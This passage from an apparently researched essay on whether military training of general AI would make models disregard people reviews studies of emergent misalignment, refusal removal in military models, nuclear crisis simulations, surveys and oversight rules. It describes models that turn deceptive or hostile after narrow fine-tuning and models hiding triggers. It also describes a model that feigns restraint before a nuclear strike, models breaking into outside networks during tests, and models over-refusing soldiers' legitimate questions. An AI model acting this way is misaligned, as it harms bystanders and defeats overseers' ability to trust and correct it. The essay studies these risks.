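| China | 1: its companies are months behind the leaders | 1: the army asks for general models for command and cyberattack |
| France | 2: has a company that trains large models | 4: the ministry has an agreement with that company |
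| Gulf states | 3: money and power, but chips need American permission | 6: mostly commercial aims |
| Britain | 4: researchers, but an American company owns the main lab | 5: little sign of a military project |
| Israel | 5: skilled staff, but few chips | 3: an intelligence unit trained its own language model |
| Russia | 6: few chips, and many experts have left | 2: Putin's remark, and AI in wartime drones |

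The order of the governments below China is approximate, and the intent column relies on weak evidence. None of these governments has publicly ordered a general AI for war. China ranks first because the PLA wants to use general models and the Chinese government wants to explore general AI, but these are separate goals stated in different documents. A Chinese company might well build a general AI within months of an American one, and the PLA would then adapt it. If Beijing put the best researchers at DeepSeek or Zhipu under military command, that would be much stronger evidence of a Chinese military project than many more PLA requests for chatbots.

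## Whether training for war makes a model disregard people

An army that obtains a general model still has to train it for war, and the third claim behind the worry is that this training would make the model disregard people in general. Turchin and Denkenberger expect an AI's values to drift towards fighting, but they argue mostly from human institutions. Experiments since 2025 give more direct evidence. Researchers train a language model to do one harmful thing, then test how it behaves when they ask about something else.

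### The insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on a narrow harmful task can make it behave badly in many unrelated situations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They trained a model on about 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The user had not asked for flawed code, and the assistant gave no warning. A user might ask for a program to store customers' records and get one that lets any stranger read them.

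*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on these coding examples, then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck. The model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training examples contained none of this.

The best-known figure, that about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had chosen in advance. Most of the model's answers were therefore still normal, but a military system that turned on people in 6% of conversations would be unusable.

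Betley and colleagues made two comparisons to help find the cause. They trained one set of models to answer the same requests with secure code, and these models behaved well. They trained another set on the same insecure code, but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as showing students what to avoid. These models did not become broadly misaligned either, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the problem. Betley and colleagues suggested that a model can make sense of the classroom examples without assuming that the assistant means harm, whereas the original examples are hard to explain any other way.

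### How often it happens

Researchers at OpenAI soon got the same effect without training on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, and the matching sets of good advice did not. When asked for quick ways to get money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice.

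Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out its own answers and a grader rewards some of them, also produced the effect. Rewarding wrong answers was enough to make a reasoning model misaligned. This matters for war because an army would probably train a planning system partly by rewarding it for success, and would not write out every correct decision by hand.

But the effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both runs. Three others did so in one run. One test sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The DeepSeek copy trained on secure code finished it with "end the friendship". The one trained on insecure code described hunting the person down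 with a gun and making them beg for their life.

Large models were more vulnerable, which is worrying because a general AI would probably be large. But the training data also mattered. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters that showed no effect from training on insecure code, yet gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice.

In these experiments, the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and was still behaving well outside that task. In five of the seven runs where the model became misaligned, stopping early prevented the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill. An army could also stop training early if it tested the model on unrelated questions during training and accepted a slightly less skilled system.

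### Why a narrow task spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Turning it up made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the bad behaviour in the misaligned models. On this account, a model learns from its training text to imitate many characters, including villains, and the harmful examples make it more likely to imitate a villain.

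Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced such features to their likely origins. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and repeatedly found stories about villainous characters and domination. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

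This explains where the villain comes from, but not why a model adopts the whole character when it only needs to write bad code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* finds that a model can learn only the narrow task, but that the general solution is more stable and efficient. Becoming bad in general seems to be simpler for a model than writing bad code while otherwise behaving well. Experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict the effect, which is a reason to distrust confident forecasts about military training, including reassuring ones.

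Researchers have not settled why the bad behaviour spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) asks whether the original model already represents the different kinds of harm as similar, which would make the spread surprising only to people. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says why the effect reaches so far is still an open question, and tries to make the competing explanations easier to compare by measuring eight kinds of bad behaviour separately.

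A company's careful training of a civilian model gives limited protection once an army fine-tunes the model on something harmful. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models that started out best aligned deteriorated most, though they warn that those models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested models whose earliest training had made them better behaved. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, they became misaligned much like the other models.

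### Giving the model a reason

If a model infers what kind of character would give the answers in its training examples, then a different reason for the answers should change what it infers. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this by putting the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of harmful training examples, then removing it before testing the model. The model still did the narrow task but behaved much better elsewhere. In one OpenAI model, misaligned answers fell from about 20% to about 3%, according to Schreiber and Goldstein. The instruction apparently explains the harmful answers, so the model infers less about its own character from them.

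*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught models this sort of framing before they saw the harmful advice. In one comparison, misalignment outside the subject of the training fell from 41% to 17%. A rate of 17% would still be alarming in any system that gives orders or controls weapons.

Dubiński and colleagues then found that giving a good reason for the insecure code in training can hide misalignment as well as prevent it. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on the classroom version of the code, and it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when they worded the questions like the training examples, saying that the answer was for a class and for legitimate purposes only, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. One answer, to a question about women and men, was that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no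 misaligned answers to questions worded the same way, so the wording alone did not cause the misalignment. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, with 0.3% of its answers misaligned.

Other remedies had the same weakness. In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes that contained poison and the rest harmless and without fish. It then answered ordinary questions normally, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. In another, GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time when told to format its reply as Python.

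Training the model on good behaviour afterwards worked better. Wang and colleagues needed only about 200 harmless examples to bring a misaligned model back to normal on their tests. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000, and a coding prompt still brought out misaligned answers 0.41% of the time.

An inspector also cannot find the triggers just by looking for familiar words. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) found that similar wording only partly predicts which prompts bring the behaviour back. A prompt is more likely to do so if it puts the model into an internal state like the one it was in during training, and two prompts can do that without looking alike.

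### What this suggests about training for war

None of these experiments used a military task, so applying them to armies is inference. The classroom comparison does suggest what to look for.

Suppose an army writes 6,000 training examples in which a model chooses targets. In one version, each example states the lawful purpose of the attack and the harm it might do to civilians, and the model sometimes declines to attack or recommends waiting. In the other, the model always picks the most destructive plan, and the examples never give a reason. The first version teaches the model that force is lawful and has limits, so any harm it learns to do may stay within those limits. The second could teach it that doing harm is its normal behavior, even toward people far from any battlefield.

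The first version might protect better than the classroom requests did, because it would also train the model to hold back. The classroom requests changed only what the user asked for, and the assistant wrote the same bad code as before.

Even the second version might do less damage than the insecure code, which betrays programmers by hiding flaws in the help they asked for. A commander who asks for a strike and gets one has not been betrayed. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the insecure code increased deception in GPT-4o more than anything else they measured, by 23 percentage points, and they suspect that the model treats an undisclosed flaw as a kind of lie. If the damage comes from betraying the user, a loyal targeting system might avoid it. But *Inoculation Prompting* also covers models that became misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art and similar subjects, which betray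 nobody, so an army could not count on loyalty to keep the harm narrow.

Rewarding a model for winning simulated battles might have a different effect. Wang and colleagues found that a model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. A model that learned to win by exploiting a simulator might likewise be harmless to civilians who asked it everyday questions and still lie to its own headquarters. It would then be closer to the AI that obeys commanders only while it suits its own aims than to one that hates everybody.

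The misaligned models in these experiments also differ somewhat from the indifferent AI that Fish expected training for war to produce. An indifferent AI puts no weight on harm to outsiders, so w is zero in the formula V − wH. A model that recommends poison or praises Nazis behaves as if w were negative, since it seems to favour harm even when nothing is gained by it. Emergent misalignment therefore shows that training on a narrow task can change how a model treats everyone, but it is weaker evidence that training for war would make a model indifferent.

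Hidden triggers would be a particular problem for armed forces. A military model that learned bad behaviour from operations orders would probably show it when given operations orders, so civilian inspectors who asked ordinary questions might find nothing wrong. A note saying that lawyers had approved a strike could also become a trigger, as the assurance of legitimate purposes did in the classroom experiment. Inspectors would need to test the model with realistic military documents, including lawful ones.

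The reason trainers give a model also does not have to be true, although Yudkowsky predicted in 2002 that lying to an AI would damage it. Researchers invented the teachers who wanted flawed code, and the models learned from the story anyway. A ruthless army could describe massacres as lawful operations and might get a model that killed the people the army named and was pleasant to everyone else.

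### Models tuned for soldiers

Some models have had military training, though of a mild kind. The American company EdgeRunner AI makes models that soldiers can run on a laptop without a network. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million questions and answers drawn from military documents and websites. The paper compares the fine-tuned model with GPT-5, then one of the best models in the world, on infantry work, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. In 12 comparisons at different levels of reasoning effort, the small model was clearly better in three and GPT-5 in two, with no clear difference in the other seven.

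The training did little harm to the model's other abilities. Its only clear loss on general tests was in school mathematics at the lowest reasoning setting. It did no worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions and on which emergently misaligned models usually do badly. This is mildly reassuring, but most of the training material was like that found in manuals, and learning to treat a wound or service a vehicle gives a model no practice in hurting anyone. The model is also small, and the small models in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments mostly did not become misaligned when trained on insecure code. A frontier model trained to plan attacks could turn out differently.

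The same company then measured how often models refuse to help soldiers. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) used 221 questions written by US Army veterans, one of whom had spent 20 years in the special forces. The veterans chose realistic, common questions that a model might treat as unsafe. Nearly all the models refused many of them. Of 31 general-purpose models, DeepSeek's R1 answered the most, at 67%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano answered the fewest, at 1.5%.

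Military fine-tuning made almost no difference to how often the model refused the veterans' questions. The original gpt-oss-20b refused 97.0% of them, and EdgeRunner 20B, which was fine-tuned on over a million records about soldiering, refused 96.7%. So a model can learn a great deal about war and still refuse to discuss killing, as its civilian developer trained it to.

The company then altered the model directly to suppress refusals. The share of soldiers' questions it answered rose from 3.0% to 69.5%, while its scores on military tasks fell by an average of only 2%. Raising the share to 93% lowered the scores by about 14%. The model also became more willing to comply with harmful requests unrelated to the military. The moderately altered version refused only 57% of a separate set of these requests, compared with about 95% for the least altered version.

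The altered model's TruthfulQA score also fell by 13%, while its scores on the other six general tests fell by no more than 4%. This resembles one symptom of emergent misalignment, but a simpler explanation is that a model that refuses requests less often may also be less likely to contradict a common misconception. Neither this paper nor the earlier one reports, in its main text, a test of whether the altered model was hostile toward people.

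### Refusing less and caring less

A model can answer every question without disregarding people. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* treats weakened refusals and emergent misalignment as separate failures, and Wang and colleagues have good evidence for the distinction. They tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, but only in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. It became broadly misaligned only after they trained it on bad advice, and was then about as misaligned as the ordinary version given the same training.

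When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers, however, models without safety training became substantially more misaligned than models with it. An army that first removed a model's refusals and then rewarded it for destructive plans might therefore be taking a greater risk than either step alone suggests. This too is an inference, because the models were rewarded for bad advice, not combat.

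Schreiber and Goldstein warn that a defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to refuse less could accidentally produce one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. They did not test that case. The result for the model that had never learned to refuse makes this outcome less likely for a careful ministry, but the effect of fine-tuning depends heavily on the examples used. Training on answers that calmly explain how a weapon works probably has a different effect from training on answers that express pleasure at the thought of using it.

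EdgeRunner's researchers want to go further and build a military model from the ground up, leaving out the training data that teaches refusals. They say it should keep other safety behaviour, and they wrote in an earlier paper that their models must follow the law of war. These aims are compatible only if the model can still tell a lawful request from an unlawful one. The veterans' questions were all legitimate, so a model that would refuse to help murder prisoners and a model that refuses nothing could both get a perfect score. A second test, made up of unlawful orders, would distinguish them.

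### Simulated crises

Other experiments put models in charge of countries. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran some of the first in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Copies of the same model played eight imaginary countries over 14 turns, choosing each turn from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three situations: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. They ran each combination ten times.

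All five models escalated to some extent, and they tended to build up their forces even when nobody had attacked. Nuclear attacks were rare among the four models that their makers had tuned to be helpful and safe. These are the shares of actions in the neutral situation:

| Model | Violent but not nuclear | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.21% |
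| Llama-2-Chat | 2.6% | 0.20% |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.7% | 7.1% |

GPT-4-Base is GPT-4 before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and behave safely. It once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." The comparison with GPT-4 suggests that civilian safety training restrained the models, so an army that undid this training might lose that restraint. But GPT-4-Base is also bad at following instructions, so some of its violent choices may have been mistakes. If two of the 27 actions were nuclear, a model choosing at random would pick a nuclear action about 7% of the time.

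These models are now very old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) repeated the exercise with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced as well. The models played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, they assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a secret action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate the confusion of a real crisis, the game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one.

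At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack occurred in 76%. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two happened when the accident rule escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing badly.

The rates are alarming, but they are hard to compare with others because Payne had no human players and every game began as a crisis between nuclear powers, with a winner to be decided. Payne cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were also very sensitive to how the researchers described the situation.

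### Why a game does not reveal settled values

GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive when a game had a deadline. In games without one, it rarely used nuclear weapons and was so restrained that it lost every time. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won 75% of the games. In one of these games, it spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, then launched a large nuclear campaign on the nineteenth, just before time ran out.

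Nobody had retrained the model between games. Payne suspects that OpenAI's safety training had given it a high threshold for violence that the threat of defeat could overcome, but admits that an outsider cannot prove this. The deadlines also came with different stories, so some other detail may have affected the results.

A prompt can change a model's choice without changing the weight the model gives to harming bystanders, which is w in the formula V − wH. Suppose a harsh plan has a military value of 10 and does 5 units of harm to bystanders, while a mild plan has a value of 6 and does none. A model with w = 1 scores the harsh plan at 10 − 5 = 5 and the mild plan at 6, so it picks the mild one. If the prompt then states that the country will cease to exist unless it wins this turn, and this raises the harsh plan's value to 20, the same model scores that plan at 20 − 5 = 15 and picks it.

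A game also gives a model a part to play. Payne's prompts described one leader as tolerant of risk and sometimes warned that an opportunity might not come again. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the decisions would have real consequences, but gave some countries goals that brought them into conflict, and they caution that the prompts probably affected the results. A model that plays a reckless president may only be doing what the prompt asked, so a nuclear strike in a game is poor evidence that the model would disregard people when doing something else. But a real army would also give its model a role, a goal and a deadline, so a real system could attack people for the same reason.

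Behaviour that persists across different prompts is better evidence of a model's values. Payne found one possible example in GPT-5.2, which kept trying to limit its attacks to military targets, even in the games where it used nuclear weapons, and never threatened civilian populations. Gemini did threaten civilians, and warned one opponent of a full nuclear strike on its cities. That difference is directly relevant to how much weight each model gave to people outside the fight. But neither model had been trained for war, so the comparison doesn't show what military training would do to either of them.

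## Whether armed forces would be more careful than companies

The precautions that those experiments suggest help only if an army takes them. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 specialists at AGI-09, a conference on general AI held in March 2009. They estimated the chance of a bad outcome for humanity in three cases, where the first general AI to pass the Turing test (passing for a human in conversation) came from the US military, a profit-seeking company or an open-source project.

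In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel summarised their results by saying that the specialists' answers "diverged wildly". Four specialists put the chance of a bad outcome above 60% whoever built the system. Only four gave the same estimate for all three builders, so most thought the builder mattered, but they disagreed about which was worst.

Later accounts of the survey differ. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that the experts lacked consensus, while *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) cites a 2017 article by Baum for the claim that a slight majority thought the US military was the most likely to produce harmful AI. Both could be right, since a majority of 11 out of 21 would disappear if one of the 11 changed their mind. A ranking also doesn't show how large the differences were. Someone who gave the military a 12% chance of producing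 harmful AI and a company 10% would count towards the majority while thinking them almost equally safe.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote three reasons given by specialists who thought the military relatively safe: it faces strong moral constraints, it has experience with security, and it is very reluctant to develop technologies that may backfire, such as biological weapons. Other specialists worried mainly about the AI itself, or about misuse by the people who controlled it. Those who fear misuse have an obvious reason to worry about armed forces, whose job includes using force.

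Armies have given up some weapons that might backfire, but often only after building them. Biological weapons are a poor example of restraint. The United States developed them for about 25 years before Richard Nixon ended the programme in 1969. The Soviet Union kept making them in secret after signing the 1972 treaty banning them, and in 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

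The survey deserves limited weight for other reasons too. Six of the 21 specialists were doctoral students, and none was a soldier or defence official, judging by the list of their jobs. Most thought that an extra $100 billion a year would make little difference to progress towards general AI, and several thought it would slow research down. Companies have since spent far more than that, and progress has been much faster than the specialists expected. Their median estimate for when AI would have an even chance of passing the Turing test was 2040. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges in five-minute conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The test meant in the survey was an hour long, but if a chatbot like this counts, the company scenario has happened.

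### Whom AI researchers trust

Ten years after AGI-09, a much larger survey found that AI researchers in America trusted the military far less than the public did. In the autumn of 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers with papers accepted at one of two leading conferences. They asked how much the researchers would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Researchers working in the United States gave the American military an average of 0.73, while the public had given it 1.56 in a similar survey. The researchers gave the United Nations 1.74, and the public gave it 1.06.

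The researchers moderately trusted most Western technology companies, though not Facebook. They trusted companies more than armed forces, but the question was about motives more than competence. A researcher might think the Air Force tests its equipment more thoroughly than any start-up and still distrust what it would do with a general AI.

The survey also suggests how a military project might lose its most cautious staff. Of the researchers, 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to if their own organisation decided to build them. Only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. People often say they would resign and then stay, but if even a third of that 31% meant it, the project would lose many of the people most likely to object to a dangerous shortcut.

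*“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), a smaller survey of 160 AI professionals at American companies, found less hostility. About 38% felt positive about working on Pentagon-funded projects, and less than a quarter felt negative. Only a minority trusted the military to develop AI in the public interest, and respondents trusted their own employers and universities most. People who had worked on Pentagon projects were more positive, perhaps because experience reassured them, or because people who disliked the idea had stayed away. Only 4% of the roughly 4,000 people contacted replied, so the percentages are rough.

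Both surveys are now mostly of historical interest, since they predate ChatGPT and the leading companies becoming Pentagon suppliers. Two newer ones asked about danger instead of trust. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) found that 40% of its respondents saw at least a 5% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that killed ten million people or more. A third of them expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. According to the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the respondents included retired American generals and former under secretaries. People who have run armed forces therefore take the danger seriously, but their concern doesn't show that they would prevent an accident.

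The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed forecasters on where a major AI disaster would come from. They most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. There is far more civilian AI to go wrong, so this ranking doesn't show that armed forces are more careful than companies.

### The nuclear record

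Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that armed forces can handle something extremely dangerous. Several countries have stored, moved and trained with them for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion.

A hydrogen bomb nearly exploded by accident on 24 January 1961, when an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell out. Each was about 250 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. One came down by parachute and went through most of the steps that lead to an explosion. In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia National Laboratories, concluded that three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms had not worked properly and that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

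The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. It is hard to tell from the lack of an explosion how much was care and how much was luck. If each accident had carried an independent 5% chance of a nuclear explosion, the chance of getting through all 32 without one would have been

0.95³² ≈ 0.19,

or about one in five. The real risk was probably lower, because several of the bombs did not contain their nuclear cores, but the record alone can't rule out a risk that few people would accept.

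The armed forces did learn from these accidents. They fitted many weapons with code locks, and they stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air after one crashed in Greenland in 1968. That year the Pentagon also required that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident, such as a fire or a crash, be below one in a million. Care has lapsed since then. In August 2007 an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and for about 36 hours nobody noticed that they were missing. After another mistake involving missile parts, the defence secretary removed the Air Force's civilian and military heads.

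No AI company has shown that its models meet a standard like one in a million, and an army would struggle to show it too. If a system fails with probability p in each test, it will pass n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). To be 95% confident that p is below one in a million, testers would need about three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use. Engineers can avoid most of this testing with a bomb, because they know which switches must close before it explodes and can test each part separately. Nobody can yet test a language model this way. One of the models that Dubiński and colleagues repaired still gave a misaligned answer to a coding prompt about once in 240 tries.

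The nuclear record is good evidence that armed forces can be disciplined with a machine when they understand its dangers, but it is weaker evidence that they would be disciplined with AI, because its designers are still discovering what the dangers are.

### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Testers must check that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must stop or request operator input if it can't finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before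 use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

OpenAI's agreement on classified work cites the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but a defence secretary can rewrite that directive without a vote in Congress. Congress has asked only that the department report any change within 30 days.

It also has gaps that matter for general AI. It doesn't apply to cyber weapons, which are among the most likely military uses of a general model, or to a system that only advises a headquarters. Some defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review if they have human supervisors, but supervision does little good if the supervisors have learned not to question the machine. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The Defense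 Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software.

Congress created the Pentagon's office for operational testing in 1983 so that the officials who buy weapons would not be the ones evaluating them. Few AI companies have anything as independent. But the office can't veto a weapon; it can only report problems to the defense secretary and to Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half.

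*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes stronger checks for a government project to build general AI. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the project from training a new model or expanding what a system is allowed to do. Auditors would examine how the project managed risk, going beyond the usual government oversight. A team not responsible for managing the risks would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage of development. The board could stop a general who wanted to move too fast, but only if the project's staff showed its members everything.

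### Accepting more risk

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argue that military use of commercial AI is weakening the standards that made defence systems fairly safe. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they trace those standards to the Cold War, when engineers began to calculate how often a nuclear system might fail and governments decided what failure rate they would tolerate. Nobody has agreed on such limits for AI. Khlaaf and West think that AI companies and safety organisations have substituted vaguer tests of their own, and have used talk of an arms race and human extinction to justify adopting AI models quickly.

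Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 supports part of their argument. In it, he told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, and to aim to use new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. That is enough time to check that a model runs on military networks and does well on a set of questions, but not for the kind of field trials that a new missile goes through.

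Khlaaf and West are less persuasive about the people who warn of extinction, since many of those people want AI development to slow down. But their argument is a problem for anyone who hopes military discipline will make up for a company's haste. When an army buys a general model, the officers may assume the company has tested it, while the company may assume the officers will limit its use. The resulting system could be less safe than either would have accepted alone. In the dispute over using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, the supplier was the more cautious side.

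### What companies promise and what their models did

AI companies publish their own safety rules, which armed forces rarely do. Anthropic issued the first major safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. These frameworks usually name dangerous abilities, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, and list the protections the company must have in place before releasing a model with one of them. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers, but not the Pentagon, to publish a framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state.

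The frameworks have sometimes changed what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous help with such weapons, so it released the model with stronger protections than before. In 2026 it kept Mythos Preview from the general public because of the model's hacking ability. That decision must have cost Anthropic some sales, which makes it better evidence of care than a written promise.

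But a company can rewrite its safety framework as easily as a defense secretary can rewrite a directive. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train a more dangerous model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

The most serious evidence against the companies is that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' networks during internal tests in 2026. Companies should test models for dangerous abilities, but such tests need a closed environment, and these models got out of theirs. The owners of the networks had not agreed to take part. Safety frameworks also concentrate on the conditions for releasing a model, but these break-ins happened during internal testing, when developers are usually least familiar with a new model.

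The incidents were much less dangerous than the Goldsboro accident, but the public learned of them much sooner. People knew in 1961 that a bomber had crashed, but Jones's judgement that a single switch had prevented a catastrophe did not become public until 2013, when the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained his report through a freedom of information request. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins the year they happened, so other laboratories could check their own test environments while the lesson was still useful. Companies also have reasons to hide accidents, including lawsuits and their share price, so outsiders can't know how many have gone unreported.

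A military cyber unit would find the same tests harder to run safely. Most companies want to know whether a model can break into networks so they can restrain it. The unit would want the model to be good at breaking in, so it would have to contain an ability it was deliberately strengthening. It would probably have better-guarded buildings than a company and stricter rules about connecting computers to the internet. But those rules depend on people following them, and in the case of the Chinese ship an analyst sent out a chatbot's conclusions without checking them.

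On this evidence, armed forces are better than companies at guarding equipment and at punishing people who break known rules. Companies know more about how their models go wrong and have been quicker to admit it. The companies' advantage probably matters more while general AI is new, because nobody can write a good rule against a failure they haven't discovered. It would matter less if companies began to hide their failures, or if armed forces hired enough people who understand the models.

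### The rules to be drafted in Geneva

International law might one day make armed forces more careful. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text. The governments did not decide whether the text would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

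The talks take place under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Even a strong text would probably not cover a general AI in a headquarters, because the negotiators' working definition, like the American one, includes only weapons that can attack without human intervention. Suppose such an AI proposes 200 targets and an officer approves each after 20 seconds. The AI has in effect planned the attack, but the system might fall outside the rules because a person approved every target. An AI that shut down a city's water supply by hacking its pumps might also fall outside them, because it would not be a conventional weapon.

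The rules would also apply to weapons and their use in war, not to the training of the model behind them. If an army put a general model into a drone, the rules might restrict the drone but let the army use the same model for planning, espionage and designing new weapons. Hibbard's proposed limit on the computing power of learning machines would have covered all of these uses.

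## How rivalry between states affects caution

Armed forces that would like to be careful with general AI may still hurry if they think an enemy is about to build it. Suppose two countries each fear that the other is training an AI to win wars. Each starts its own project and cuts safety tests to save time. Spies on each side then report the other's project, which seems to confirm the fear. Both countries may end up with a badly tested weapon that neither would have built without a rival.

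Something like this happened with the atomic bomb. In 1939 refugee physicists warned Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build one, and fear of a German bomb drove the early American work. Germany never came close. American investigators learned this from captured papers in late 1944, but by then the Manhattan Project had other purposes, including the war against Japan, and it continued. Joseph Rotblat was almost the only physicist to leave. The Soviet Union, which now had a real American bomb to fear, tested its own in 1949. Hurrying was reasonable in 1942, when nobody could have known that Germany would fail, but the American bomb remained after the German threat was gone.

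### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of teams competing to make the first AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

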